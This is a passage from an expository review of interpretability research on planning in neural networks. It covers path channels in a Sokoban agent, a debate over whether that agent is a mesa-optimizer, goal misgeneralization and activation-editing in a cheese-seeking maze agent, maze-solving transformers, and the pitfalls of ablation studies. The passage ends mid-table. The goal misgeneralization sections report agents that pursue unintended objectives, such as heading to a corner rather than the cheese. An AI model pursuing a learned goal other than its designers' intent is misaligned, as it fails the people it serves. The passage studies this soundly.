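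By the end of training, the average weight from a direction to itself is about 0.5, and the average weight from one direction to another is about −0.2. We can see the effect by ignoring everything else in the network. If two directions have activations a and b, one round of competition gives

a′ = 0.5a − 0.2b

b′ = 0.5b − 0.2a

After each round, the difference between the two activations is 0.7 times what it was, but their sum is only 0.3 times what it was. The stronger direction's lead, as a share of the total, therefore grows by a factor of about 2.3 per round. A 5% lead passes 100% after four rounds, which means the weaker activation has fallen below zero. In the real network, other inputs keep the stronger direction active.

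The researchers found weights close to zero for the first 10 million training steps and a complete winner-takes-all pattern by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. This was before the 70-million-step mark, by which point the agent had gained most of its benefit from thinking time. We would expect this order if competition contributes to the benefit, but the timing alone can't establish that it does.

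### A level with two equal routes

In one of the researchers' handmade levels, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The two routes are equally long. Counting ticks from the start of the level, with three ticks before each action, the plan develops as follows:

| Tick | What happens in the box-movement channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Both routes are already visible, because the encoder has started segments at the box and the target. On the box's square, the down and right activations are about equal. |
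| 3 to 5 | Kernels extend the segments in straight lines and around the corners. Negative values stop them at the target and at obstacles. |
| 6 | Down has suppressed right on the box's square, just before the agent's second action. |
| 7 to 8 | The network finishes extending the plan, and the route that starts with right fades. |

Going down first and going right first are equally good in this level. The agent chooses down because the weights with which a direction strengthens itself happen to be larger for down than for right.

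The researchers then set the kernels connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes stayed active, and the network did not settle on one. They had predicted this specific effect, so it is good evidence for the competition. However, the result comes from a single level designed to produce a tie, and in many ordinary levels one route may be stronger from the start.

### Tests on ordinary and larger levels

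If the path channels hold the plan, the agent should perform worse when the information accumulated in them is removed. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the previous observation with an empty memory, then replaced the activations in one group of channels with those from this run. This removes the information that the group accumulated over earlier steps but keeps what the network can compute in a single step.

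On medium-difficulty levels, replacing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Replacing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Since the path group is larger, the researchers also replaced 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The path channels evidently carry most of the information that the agent needs from earlier steps, though not all of it. (A later section discusses what such a result can show about where planning happens.)

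The researchers also used their explanation to repair a failure. The agent could not solve zigzag levels of 16 × 16 or more, and it failed when they enlarged the level with the fork from 20 × 20 to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. It failed because activations in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. If each square passed on 90% of its activation, for example, only 1.5% would remain after 40 squares. The training levels were only 10 × 10, so training put little pressure on the network to prevent this.

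Multiplying the kernels that update the network's hidden state by 1.2 kept the activations from fading so quickly. Without retraining, the agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 and the 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork. For the 40 × 40 level, the paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan at 1.4 that gets stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere change chaotically.

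This success is strong evidence that the researchers understand something about the network, but they changed far more than the path channels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, which suggests that extending routes also depends on parts of the network they have not explained.

To check that the mechanism was not specific to one training run, they examined four more agents of the same design. An automatic method labelled a channel if its activations predicted future moves accurately enough. It found 21 to 28 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels in each agent, and all four had both short-term and long-term channels. The agents also had similar kernels for extending routes straight ahead. The pattern of competition appeared in most of the networks, but not with equal clarity. The automatic labels are approximate, with an F1 score of 73.7% for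 finding box and agent channels. All of these agents share the DRC's layout, which encourages square-by-square plans, so a transformer trained on Sokoban might learn something quite different.

### How close this is to search

A textbook bidirectional search keeps two sets of positions: those reached from the start and those from which the goal can be reached. At each step, it takes a position from either set, uses the rules to find the positions one action away, and adds any it has not seen. When the sets share a position, it joins the two halves of the route. The agent has rough counterparts to most of these parts.

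| Textbook bidirectional search | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|
| Complete positions, including the player and every box | No complete positions; the network plans for each box separately |
| Rules that give the positions one action away | Kernels that activate the next square, with negative values at obstacles |
| Two sets that grow from the start and the goal | Segments that grow from boxes and targets |
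| A record of how the program reached each position | Directions stored in the path channels |
| A guess about what to explore first | Straight lines before turns, with an unexplained pull towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares |
| A rule for choosing a route, such as the lowest cost | The strongest activation |

The lack of complete positions is the most serious difference. Whether a push is possible depends on where the other boxes are and whether the agent can get behind the box. A program that searched through complete positions would take this into account automatically. An agent that plans each box separately needs some other way to coordinate them, and the endless swapping of two boxes described earlier may show what happens without one. Yet the agent solves nearly all ordinary levels, so it must usually coordinate the boxes. The researchers can't explain how it decides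 when to switch from one box to another.

The agent comes closer to meeting the definitions of planning given earlier. It drops a route that leads into a wall, using a predicted consequence to reject a plan, which satisfies Bush and colleagues' requirement at least in a simple form. Taufeeque and colleagues' stricter definition of search requires comparing several plans, and their probe study had found no sign that the agent held more than one at a time. In the level with two equal routes, there is evidence that it does, and the competition between the routes provides a way to select one. It is less clear that the agent evaluates where the routes lead.

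In one experiment, the researchers built a level with two routes to the target, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and started the network with both nearly complete in its hidden state. When each route had two squares left, the network completed both and kept the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation because of the straight-line kernels. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter route had two, the network kept the shorter one.

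The network picked the route that connected first or arrived with more strength, regardless of total length. In ordinary play, this usually favours short routes because the network starts all routes at the same time and extends them at about the same speed. But the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, so a proper evaluation would have favoured the 7-square route in both cases.

This does not rule out search. A breadth-first search, which explores all routes of one step, then all routes of two steps, and so on, also returns the first route to reach the goal. It finds a shortest route without scoring any of them, because it explores shorter routes first. If that counts as search, the agent's procedure can reasonably be called a local and unreliable form of search. The case for calling it search is much weaker under the stricter definition, which requires a comparison of predicted outcomes.

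A simpler network shows that spreading activations can find a path without such a comparison. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network trained to draw the path between two points in a maze, with the correct path as its target. It was trained on 9 × 9 mazes and also worked on a 33 × 33 one. The author infers from its outputs at each step that the network marks the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both values through the corridors. At a junction, the spread pauses until only one corridor is undecided. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one path between the endpoints and no alternatives to compare.

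The Sokoban agent can hold two workable routes and drop one, but its backtracking resembles dead-end filling, and some of its choices look arbitrary. Taufeeque and colleagues report that moving the agent one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which plan it selects even when this does not affect the best solution. They call the influences behind such choices heuristics, and suspect that the channels they could not label contribute to these heuristics on difficult levels.

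### The claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer

Some of the same researchers had already called the agent a mesa-optimizer in *Pacing Outside the Box*, mainly because it performed better with more thinking time. A commenter objected that a mesa-optimizer must by definition search internally, and that the extra time might only allow more complicated processing of the board, as in a deeper network. The path channels answer part of this objection by showing that the network uses extra ticks to extend routes, abandon some of them and settle conflicts.

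In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues make the claim again with an argument based on the network's mechanism:

1. The agent builds and revises several possible routes inside the network.
2. The strength of a route's activations determines whether it survives, so these activations work like a value function, meaning an estimate of how good each option is.
3. The agent learned this value function, and it differs from the reward used in training, because it ignores the cost of each step.
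4. The agent therefore selects plans by a learned objective of its own, which makes it a mesa-optimizer.

They consider the difference in the third premise harmless, but it would make the agent a small example of the mismatched objectives that concern Hubinger and colleagues.

The second premise is the weak point. A value function assigns each option a number that represents something about its outcome, such as the expected reward. The strength of a path channel also reflects how far the route has grown, how straight it is, and which direction has larger weights. In the level with two equal routes, the agent chose down over right although the outcomes were identical. These factors help determine which route survives, but that doesn't make them estimates of the route's worth.

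Taufeeque and colleagues could reply that a value function may be inaccurate, since a chess program that overrates knights still evaluates positions. But we can say what the chess program's numbers are supposed to measure, and so what its errors are about. For the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the agent values finding a valid plan in as few steps of computation as possible. However, any network that spreads activations at a steady speed and locks in the result would tend to settle on the first route to connect. If this were enough for an objective, any process that stops at the first solution would have the objective of stopping early.

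The network's separate estimate of future reward includes the penalty for each step, and Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels. The final layers produce this estimate after the plan is in place and don't feed it back into the layers that build the plan, so the agent doesn't use it to choose its route.

Another objection concerns the words "explicitly represented" in the definition of an optimizer. In a conventional search program, a programmer can change what the program searches for by replacing only the scoring rule. In the Sokoban agent, the same activations store the route, extend it and determine whether the agent keeps it. Hubinger and colleagues do not require a separate component for the objective, so this doesn't settle whether the agent is an optimizer. But when a plan and its supposed score are the same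 number, it is hard to identify an objective separate from the procedure that builds the plan.

The researchers have used more cautious language elsewhere. The conference abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues describes a "bidirectional planning-like algorithm" and part of a learned transition model, without mentioning a value function or mesa-optimization. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, still present the agent as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but with only "sort of a value function". This qualification affects the most important part of the claim, because the slides' definition of search also requires evaluating plans.

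The agent is at most a very limited optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* calls the maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says the network's range of goals is too narrow for it to be very useful for studying more capable systems. The Sokoban agent handles a much harder task, but its kernels are still specialized for moving boxes to targets on a grid. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box* accepted that the agent seemed to plan but doubted that it would behave as if it were maximizing a consistent measure of success.

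A better test of the claim would change what the agent pursues without changing how it plans. Researchers could edit the channels that mark targets so that they indicate an empty square, then check whether the kernels build a sensible route there and the agent follows it. If so, this would show that the network has a goal representation that its planning uses. To show that it also has an objective for comparing plans, researchers would need to find activations that rank routes by some property of their outcomes, and reverse the ranking by editing those activations.

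## Goal representations in maze-solving networks

Mini and colleagues wrote one large value into activations in the maze network that normally track the cheese's location, and the agent often walked to the spot they had marked. This is some of the most direct evidence that a trained network represents a goal. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because a network can represent a destination without working out the route in advance. A similar experiment on the Sokoban agent would move its internal marker for a target and test whether the agent heads for the new location.

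### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network so they could study goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. The earlier example of an agent that goes to red objects instead of doors was imagined.

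In the simplest version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When it appeared elsewhere in tests, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, each with a larger area where the cheese could appear. Agents trained with larger areas found the cheese more often in tests, but they kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In another game, the agent had to collect a coin that was normally at the right-hand end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this reliance on location.

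The formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a test level:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum runs over rewards R that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed policies d that pursue nothing in particular. In both, η is the prior probability of each reward or policy. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the tests but its paths are, on average, more probable under the first sum than under the second. Because this definition concerns only behaviour, an agent could meet it without any activations that represent a corner or a piece of cheese, so researchers have to look for those separately.

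Mini and colleagues chose the agent whose training area was 5 × 5 squares because its behaviour is mixed. In some mazes it goes to the cheese, in others towards the top-right corner, and occasionally somewhere else. Agents with a training area of 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right region.

### When the agent goes for the cheese

In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the corner are the same at first and then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent once in each of about 5,000 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training area, then tried to predict from the layout whether the agent would reach the cheese.

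The agent reached it in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting success would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The researchers conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. The model is still wrong in more than a sixth of the mazes, but some errors are unavoidable because the agent picks its moves at random according to the network's probabilities.

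Because of the walls, cheese two squares away in a straight line may take forty steps to reach. The reward depends on getting there, so an agent that weighed the rewards of different routes would have reason to count only the steps. If straight-line distance affects the choice even when the number of steps is the same, the agent seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks. The whole maze is always visible, so this cannot be because distant cheese is out of sight.

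The evidence for this effect is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are highly correlated (0.886), so their effects are hard to separate. Removing the straight-line distance from the model lowers its accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%. Across 13 agents with different training areas, the estimated effect of straight-line distance was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one, while the other two distances had the expected sign in all 13. Mini and colleagues are more cautious about the effect of straight-line distance than about that of the number of steps.

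The distance from the cheese to the corner has a clearer effect, and removing this variable lowers the model's accuracy to 75.9%. In an earlier write-up by Mini and colleagues, the agent makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner in one maze, but will not make a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner in another. This too is hard to explain if the agent only compares route lengths, but it fits an agent that learned to value cheese in the places where it appeared during training.

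### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers moved the cheese around mazes, looked at how the 128 channels halfway through the network changed, and picked out by eye 11 that seemed to track the cheese. In channel 55, for instance, activations are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese.

They then used the resampling test described earlier, in which a donor maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, donors with the cheese in the same place changed the network's most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases, compared with 40% for donors with the cheese in a different place.

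The difference supports the claim that the channels mainly pass the cheese's location to later layers. We would not expect the second figure to be 100%, since the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the agent may ignore it as it sometimes ignores real cheese. The 11% is a bigger problem for the claim, because it means the channels also carry something else that affects the choice.

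A second measurement averaged the change in action probabilities over all the free squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The average effects are small, partly because most squares lie in corridors, where there is little to decide. Only the cheese channels have a larger effect when the cheese's location changes, as the hypothesis predicts. But replacing them has a larger effect than replacing other channels even when the cheese stays in place. Mini and colleagues admit that this is weaker support than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels that are unusually influential in general.

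### Redirecting the agent with one activation

To redirect the agent, the researchers set a single activation in channel 55, one of 32,768 at that layer, to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The edit often sends the agent to the part of the maze that corresponds to that activation's position, even past the real cheese. Some places are much harder to target than others, and the edit sometimes fails to redirect the agent.

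To measure this, they calculated a path score for every square of a maze, editing the activation that corresponds to that square each time. If the direct path to the square takes t steps, and the network gives probability π_i to the correct action at step i, the score is

(π_1 × π_2 × … × π_t)^(1/t)

This is the typical probability of a correct step, so paths of different lengths can be compared. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

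These scores don't measure how likely the agent is to arrive. If each step of a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent follows the whole path without a wrong move or pause only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰). At 0.695, it does so 2.6% of the time. In either case, it may still arrive after a detour. The averages also include squares on the way to the top-right corner, which the agent would tend to visit even without an edit.

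Edits raised the score at every distance from the path to the corner, but scores were lower for targets further from that path. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese outside the 11 channels. An artificial spike may also be a poor imitation of the pattern that real cheese produces, which would lower the score even if only the 11 channels were involved. If there are several mechanisms, disabling one may have little effect, a problem for ablation discussed in the next section.

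### Subtracting one run from another

The researchers also edited all 32,768 activations together. They calculated the cheese vector from runs at the starting square, then subtracted it at every later step. Mini and colleagues give a toy example with two activations, which are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, so the cheese vector is their difference, (1, 1).

At the starting square, subtracting the vector must, by simple arithmetic, make the network behave as if there were no cheese. This is not guaranteed once the mouse has moved, because the activations are different. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made the agent's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so subtracting the vector does more than disturb the network.

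Subtracting the vector seems to hide cheese at one location from the agent, rather than reduce a general desire for cheese. A vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector has almost no effect, probably because the cheese is already visible. If the vector represented a general desire, we would expect it to work wherever the cheese was, and adding it to make the agent pursue cheese more strongly. This interpretation is only an approximation, because in a few mazes subtracting the vector and removing the cheese led to different behaviour.

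Adding a "top-right vector", computed from a maze altered so that its open squares reach further into the top-right corner, draws the agent towards that corner. Subtracting the vector does not keep the agent away. When researchers add this vector and subtract the cheese vector at the same time, the agent shows both effects, which is evidence that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately.

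### Does the network represent a goal?

A reader commenting on the write-up asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that any motivation will turn out to consist of parts that are not motivations, and that the word "motivation" refers to a circuit that draws the agent to wherever the cheese appears.

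Channel 55 encodes a location, and later layers make the agent approach it. In a network that avoided cheese, an identical channel could drive the agent away, so the channel alone does not make the location a goal. The cheese channels still meet the earlier definition of a goal representation, since editing them redirects the agent, but they meet it imperfectly because the agent does not always follow them. They also do not represent everything the agent pursues, since it heads for the top right when there is no cheese.

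By definition, a mesa-objective would also require the network to use the location to score alternative actions or routes it had worked out internally, and none of these experiments tests for that.

### Does the network compute a route?

Retargeting doesn't show how the network gets from the marked square to its next step, because it changes only the destination. The later layers might find the whole path from the mouse to the mark, or they might only favour whichever open direction seems to lead towards it. In either case, moving the mark will send the mouse somewhere else.

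The network must use some information about the walls, because it can solve its training mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 online post, looked for the result of that processing in the last convolutional layer of the same network. The author built two mazes that differed in the position of one wall, so that the path to the cheese led up in one and right in the other. The activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. Rotated versions of the mazes confirmed that the total was high only when the path to the cheese led up. Channel 73 responds in the same way to paths that lead right.

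These channels explain some of the misgeneralization. At decision squares where channel 73 had a total above 30, the agent went right in 98% of cases when the cheese was in its training area, and right was always the way to the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of cases, but this led to the cheese in only 33% and to the top-right corner in 65%. The last layers apparently still follow the signal, but the signal often points to the corner.

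An intervention supports this. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time with channel 121 set to zero, compared with 40% without the change.

The direction channels come closer to representing a route than the cheese channels do, because their signal depends on the walls as well as the cheese. But they give only the next step. Taufeeque and colleagues showed that the Sokoban agent represents squares further along its path, but nobody has shown this for the maze-solving network. The evidence so far fits two accounts.

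| Finding | If the network plans a route | If it follows cues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent walks along corridors to an edited location | Later layers work out the path to that location | The location favours moves that seem to lead there, and learned rules about walls do the rest |
| Edits work less well far from the path to the corner | Training taught it to find routes only to the top-right region | The cue is too weak to overcome the pull of the corner |
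| Straight-line distance may affect whether the agent pursues the cheese | It affects the choice of goal, before the network works out the route | The cue weakens with visual distance |
| One wall switches the signal in the last convolutional layer | The network has traced which way connects to the cheese | The wall changes a pattern that the network associates with a direction |

The cue-following account seems simpler for the second and third findings, since we would expect both from a pull that fades with distance. The fourth is harder to explain this way, at least if the wall is far from the mouse. An agent that only moved closer to the cheese would get stuck behind walls, so any cues the network follows must include a good deal about the layout. The network has no memory, so if it computes a route, it must do so again at every step.

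The mazes have no loops, so only one route connects the agent to any destination. This rules out a useful experiment that Bush and colleagues ran in Sokoban, where they edited the agent's plan and it took a longer route to the same place.

### Maps in maze-solving transformers

*Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained to write out complete paths through mazes. The text for each maze lists which neighbouring squares are connected, in random order, then gives the start and the target. The transformer must continue it with the squares of the shortest path. Unlike the cheese agent, it learns by imitating correct solutions.

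Their best model had about 9.6 million parameters. Linear probes could reconstruct nearly the whole maze from the model's activations at a single token, the one that marks the start of the path, so the model has something like a map before it writes its first move. The probes worked best at the second layer. Some attention heads connected each square on the path with the squares reachable from it in one step.

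Its paths sometimes went through walls. On 6 × 6 mazes without loops, 99.2% of its paths ended at the target, but only 84.0% were valid, meaning that they avoided walls. A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, reached the target in 94.5% of the same mazes, but only 37.5% of its paths were valid. Both models ended at the target more reliably than they produced a valid route, so the two abilities need separate tests. The best model was also less accurate at the first fork, where the choice of route matters most, than at a random step of the path (86.7% compared with 98.0%).

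The probes could not show that the models used the map. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested this in two larger transformers, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations after the first layer as a combination of a few features from a large set. One transformer represented each connection in the maze with its own feature. The other used two features per connection, one of which was shared by all connections.

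When the researchers switched on the feature for a connection that did not exist, the model often produced a path through the wall there. Switching features off was less effective. The transformer with the shared feature followed an added connection in 35% of cases but failed completely when its input text contained the same longer list of connections, so it could evidently handle more connections internally than in its input.

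Unlike retargeting, this edit changes only the map and leaves the target in place, so a new path shows that the model uses the layout to decide how to get there. If the path changes several squares before the new opening, the model must have considered a later part of the route when it chose an earlier step. The overall success rates combine such cases with those where the opening is right next to the path, so they don't measure how far ahead the models look. A map also differs from a plan because it shows only which moves are possible, and the network still has to choose among them.

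### Networks that draw the whole route

Recurrent maze solvers compute complete routes, since their output is a picture of the maze with the path marked. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trained such networks on small mazes and tested them on large ones. The networks solved about half of the large mazes when run for the same number of iterations as in training, and more when run for additional iterations.

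*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) examines two later solvers of this kind, both trained on 9 × 9 mazes. One, DT-Net, solved all of its test mazes up to 99 × 99 when it could repeat its computation 3,000 times. Taken alone, this result suggests that the network had learned a general method for solving mazes.

DT-Net was trained only on mazes whose starting square was a dead end. When the starting square could have several open neighbours, its accuracy on mazes of the original size fell from 100% to 72%. Adding loops to the mazes also lowered its accuracy sharply, and extra repetitions did not help.

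DT-Net appears to fill in dead ends until only the path is left, the same method that the post described earlier proposed for its recurrent maze network. This would explain DT-Net's errors on mazes with loops, because a loop has no dead end to fill. Knutson and colleagues ran an ordinary dead-end-filling program on 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, and DT-Net's output was identical to the program's in 98.8% of them, mistakes included. The two still differ, since the program, unlike DT-Net, would have no trouble with an open starting square.

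Like that earlier network, DT-Net can compute an entire route without comparing alternatives. The cheese agent's training mazes had no loops either, so training never required it to choose between routes to the same place.

Adding a small share of looped mazes to the training data greatly improved the solvers' overall accuracy. But the solvers then did worse on larger mazes, and Knutson and colleagues could no longer identify an algorithm that matched the solvers' output. A network that solves more kinds of maze may be harder to describe as following any one algorithm.

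### Newer studies of maze agents

More recent work has mostly extended the findings about goals. Trim and Grayston's *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found features for walls and pathways inside a maze agent, along with the familiar bias towards the top right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looked for training methods that avoid goal misgeneralization, using a rebuilt version of the cheese-in-the-corner task with a setting for how often the cheese appears elsewhere.

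The largest study is Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes, and then trained copies of these agents to find a second object. This produced 108 agents trained without distracting objects. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, with 100 runs per pair.

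Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers A to B as

1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If object A scores one point more than object B, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. An agent's preferences outside training are therefore fairly consistent, though nothing in its training required this.

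Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the cheese agent first learned to go to the corner, then to the cheese, and never completely lost the first habit. The persistence of earlier preferences makes that guess more plausible, but the comparison is loose because the cheese agent had the same reward throughout its training.

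Some preferences seem to depend on the particular objects and networks, so a list of preferences from one agent may not carry over to another. Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced their agents more than colour. Colour mattered more in an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

The score model describes choices between objects and would fit equally well whether an agent planned its path or followed cues, so whether agents plan routes is about as unsettled as it was in 2023. An agent trained on mazes with loops would allow a better test. Researchers could look for activations that mark squares along one of two routes to the cheese, suppress them, and see whether the agent takes the other route. If it did, and the channels that track the cheese stayed the same, the agent would have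 a planned route as well as a goal.

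## What disabling parts of a network shows about where planning happens

Several of the experiments described so far disabled part of a network and measured the damage. It is tempting to read the result as a location: the network can't plan without this part, so the planning must happen there. Taufeeque and colleagues come close to this when they conclude from their ablation that the computations essential for long-term planning mostly happen in the path channels. Written out, the inference is:

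1. When researchers disable component X, the network stops playing skilfully.
2. The damage comes from losing what X does in normal play.
3. What X does in normal play is planning.
4. No other part of the network does the same work.
5. So planning happens in X.

An ablation is direct evidence only for the first of these claims. The others need separate evidence, because each could be false even if the first is true.

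### Damage depends on the positions and the settings

None of the Leela experiments shows a collapse in skilled play. Jenner and colleagues measured the log-odds of one move in selected puzzles, and the network often still preferred that move after they cut the connection in L12H12. The Sokoban ablation is stronger evidence about skilled play because it measured how many levels the agent solved.

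Disabling part of a network may cause severe damage only on certain inputs. Disabling head L12H12 has an unusually strong effect in puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, but in some other kinds of puzzle no single head has a strong effect. A researcher who had started with those puzzles would have had no reason to single out L12H12.

Changing one setting can also change which parts of a network are important, even when the weights stay the same. In the September 2026 study described earlier, Litman disabled Maia-3's attention heads one at a time and found that the important ones were deeper on average when the network imitated stronger players.

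For forks of the king and queen by a pawn, knight, bishop or rook, this average moved deeper at each of 18 steps in rating. The total shift was less than one layer for each piece, but the effects of some individual heads changed a lot. Removing L2H8, an early head, changed a fork's raw score by between 0.5 and 0.75 at all ratings. The effects of two later heads, L5H2 and L7H12, grew four- to eightfold for knight forks, and at a rating of 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect of all heads.

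An ablation study at a rating of 700 would probably have identified head L2H8 as important for knight forks, while one at 2500 would have identified L5H2 and L7H12. Each finding would have been correct for the rating tested. Litman thinks the network keeps using the early head and adds more specialized ones as the rating rises, rather than switching to a new circuit.

The shift to deeper layers could have been a side effect of the network's stronger preference for good moves at higher ratings. Litman checked this with blunders that leave a piece open to capture. The network gives these moves less probability as the rating rises, yet the computation behind them also moved deeper, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. A measure without ablation, the depth at which a fork's raw score first passes 75% of its final value, rose in much the same way. But the main experiment removes one head at a time, so it could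 miss heads that can replace each other.

### Activations that never occur in normal play

Setting a component to zero can do damage simply by giving later layers an unusual input, and how unusual that input is varies by component.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure how far an ablation goes. They studied language models judging pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. Suppose a unit has the activation a on the true statement and a′ on the false one. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the unit to a value v then amounts to a dose of

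λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite statement. If the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, the midpoint is 2, and setting the unit to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the unit twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement would. If the two activations were 0.5 and −0.5, the same ablation would give a dose of 0. Setting two units to zero can therefore give them very different doses, so comparing the resulting damage can be misleading.

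Normalization causes another distortion. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so removing one contribution magnifies what is left. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 of the correct answer's raw score of 20, and removing that head makes the rescaling magnify everything else by 2%. The remaining 19.5 becomes 19.89, so the score falls by 0.11 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that setting a helpful head to zero sometimes raised the correct answer's score for this reason. Leela rescales its activations 30 times in each run, so similar distortions are possible.

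The main game studies are partly protected against these problems. Jenner and colleagues set the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero, which left the head in a far less normal state than removing the one weight did, but caused much less damage. Abnormality alone therefore probably doesn't explain the effect of that one weight. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues recomputed the path channels from the previous observation instead of leaving them at zero, which keeps the values closer to those in training. The maze researchers used activations from real mazes.

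### Essential parts that do not plan

A component can be essential because it is a relay, passing on the result of a computation that happens elsewhere. Cutting the cable between a computer and its monitor leaves the screen blank, but the cable does not compute the picture. Components that supply information about the board can be just as essential. Leela would play terribly if researchers disabled its input, even though the input does not do the planning.

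The four channels that copy the Sokoban agent's next action across the board are a clear example of a relay. They only repeat a direction that other channels have already determined, but we would place planning in them if we located it by control over behaviour.

A more selective deficit might be more informative. If disabling a component ruins only one ability, the component may be specialized for that ability. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this kind of reasoning on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the processor of an early games console, which has 3,510 transistors, and disabled the transistors one at a time, checking each time whether the processor could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

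Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the rest stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. A transistor can be necessary for only one game because that game needs an operation that the other two can start without. The usual reasoning might still identify it as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

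The processor is an imperfect comparison for a neural network. Engineers designed it to run any program, while training shaped Leela for one game, so Leela's parts may be more specialized. A transistor is also much simpler than an attention head. But the processor still shows that disabling a part can impair only one task even if the part isn't specialized for that task. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate and L12H17 in lines that don't, but that doesn't justify calling them a checkmate head and a non-checkmate head. They might perform the same operation on different board patterns, each more common in one kind of line.

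Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation at every step. Jenner and colleagues tried something similar by selecting puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead. But these puzzles also require the network to recognize the pieces, find legal moves and judge the king's safety, and disabling part of the network can disrupt any of these.

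### Two components that share the work

The remaining premise is that no other part of the network performs the same function. The simplest example has two components, A and B. Let v be the network's performance with a given set of components working, where v is 1 if the network plays well and 0 if it fails.

| Working components | v if either is enough | v if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
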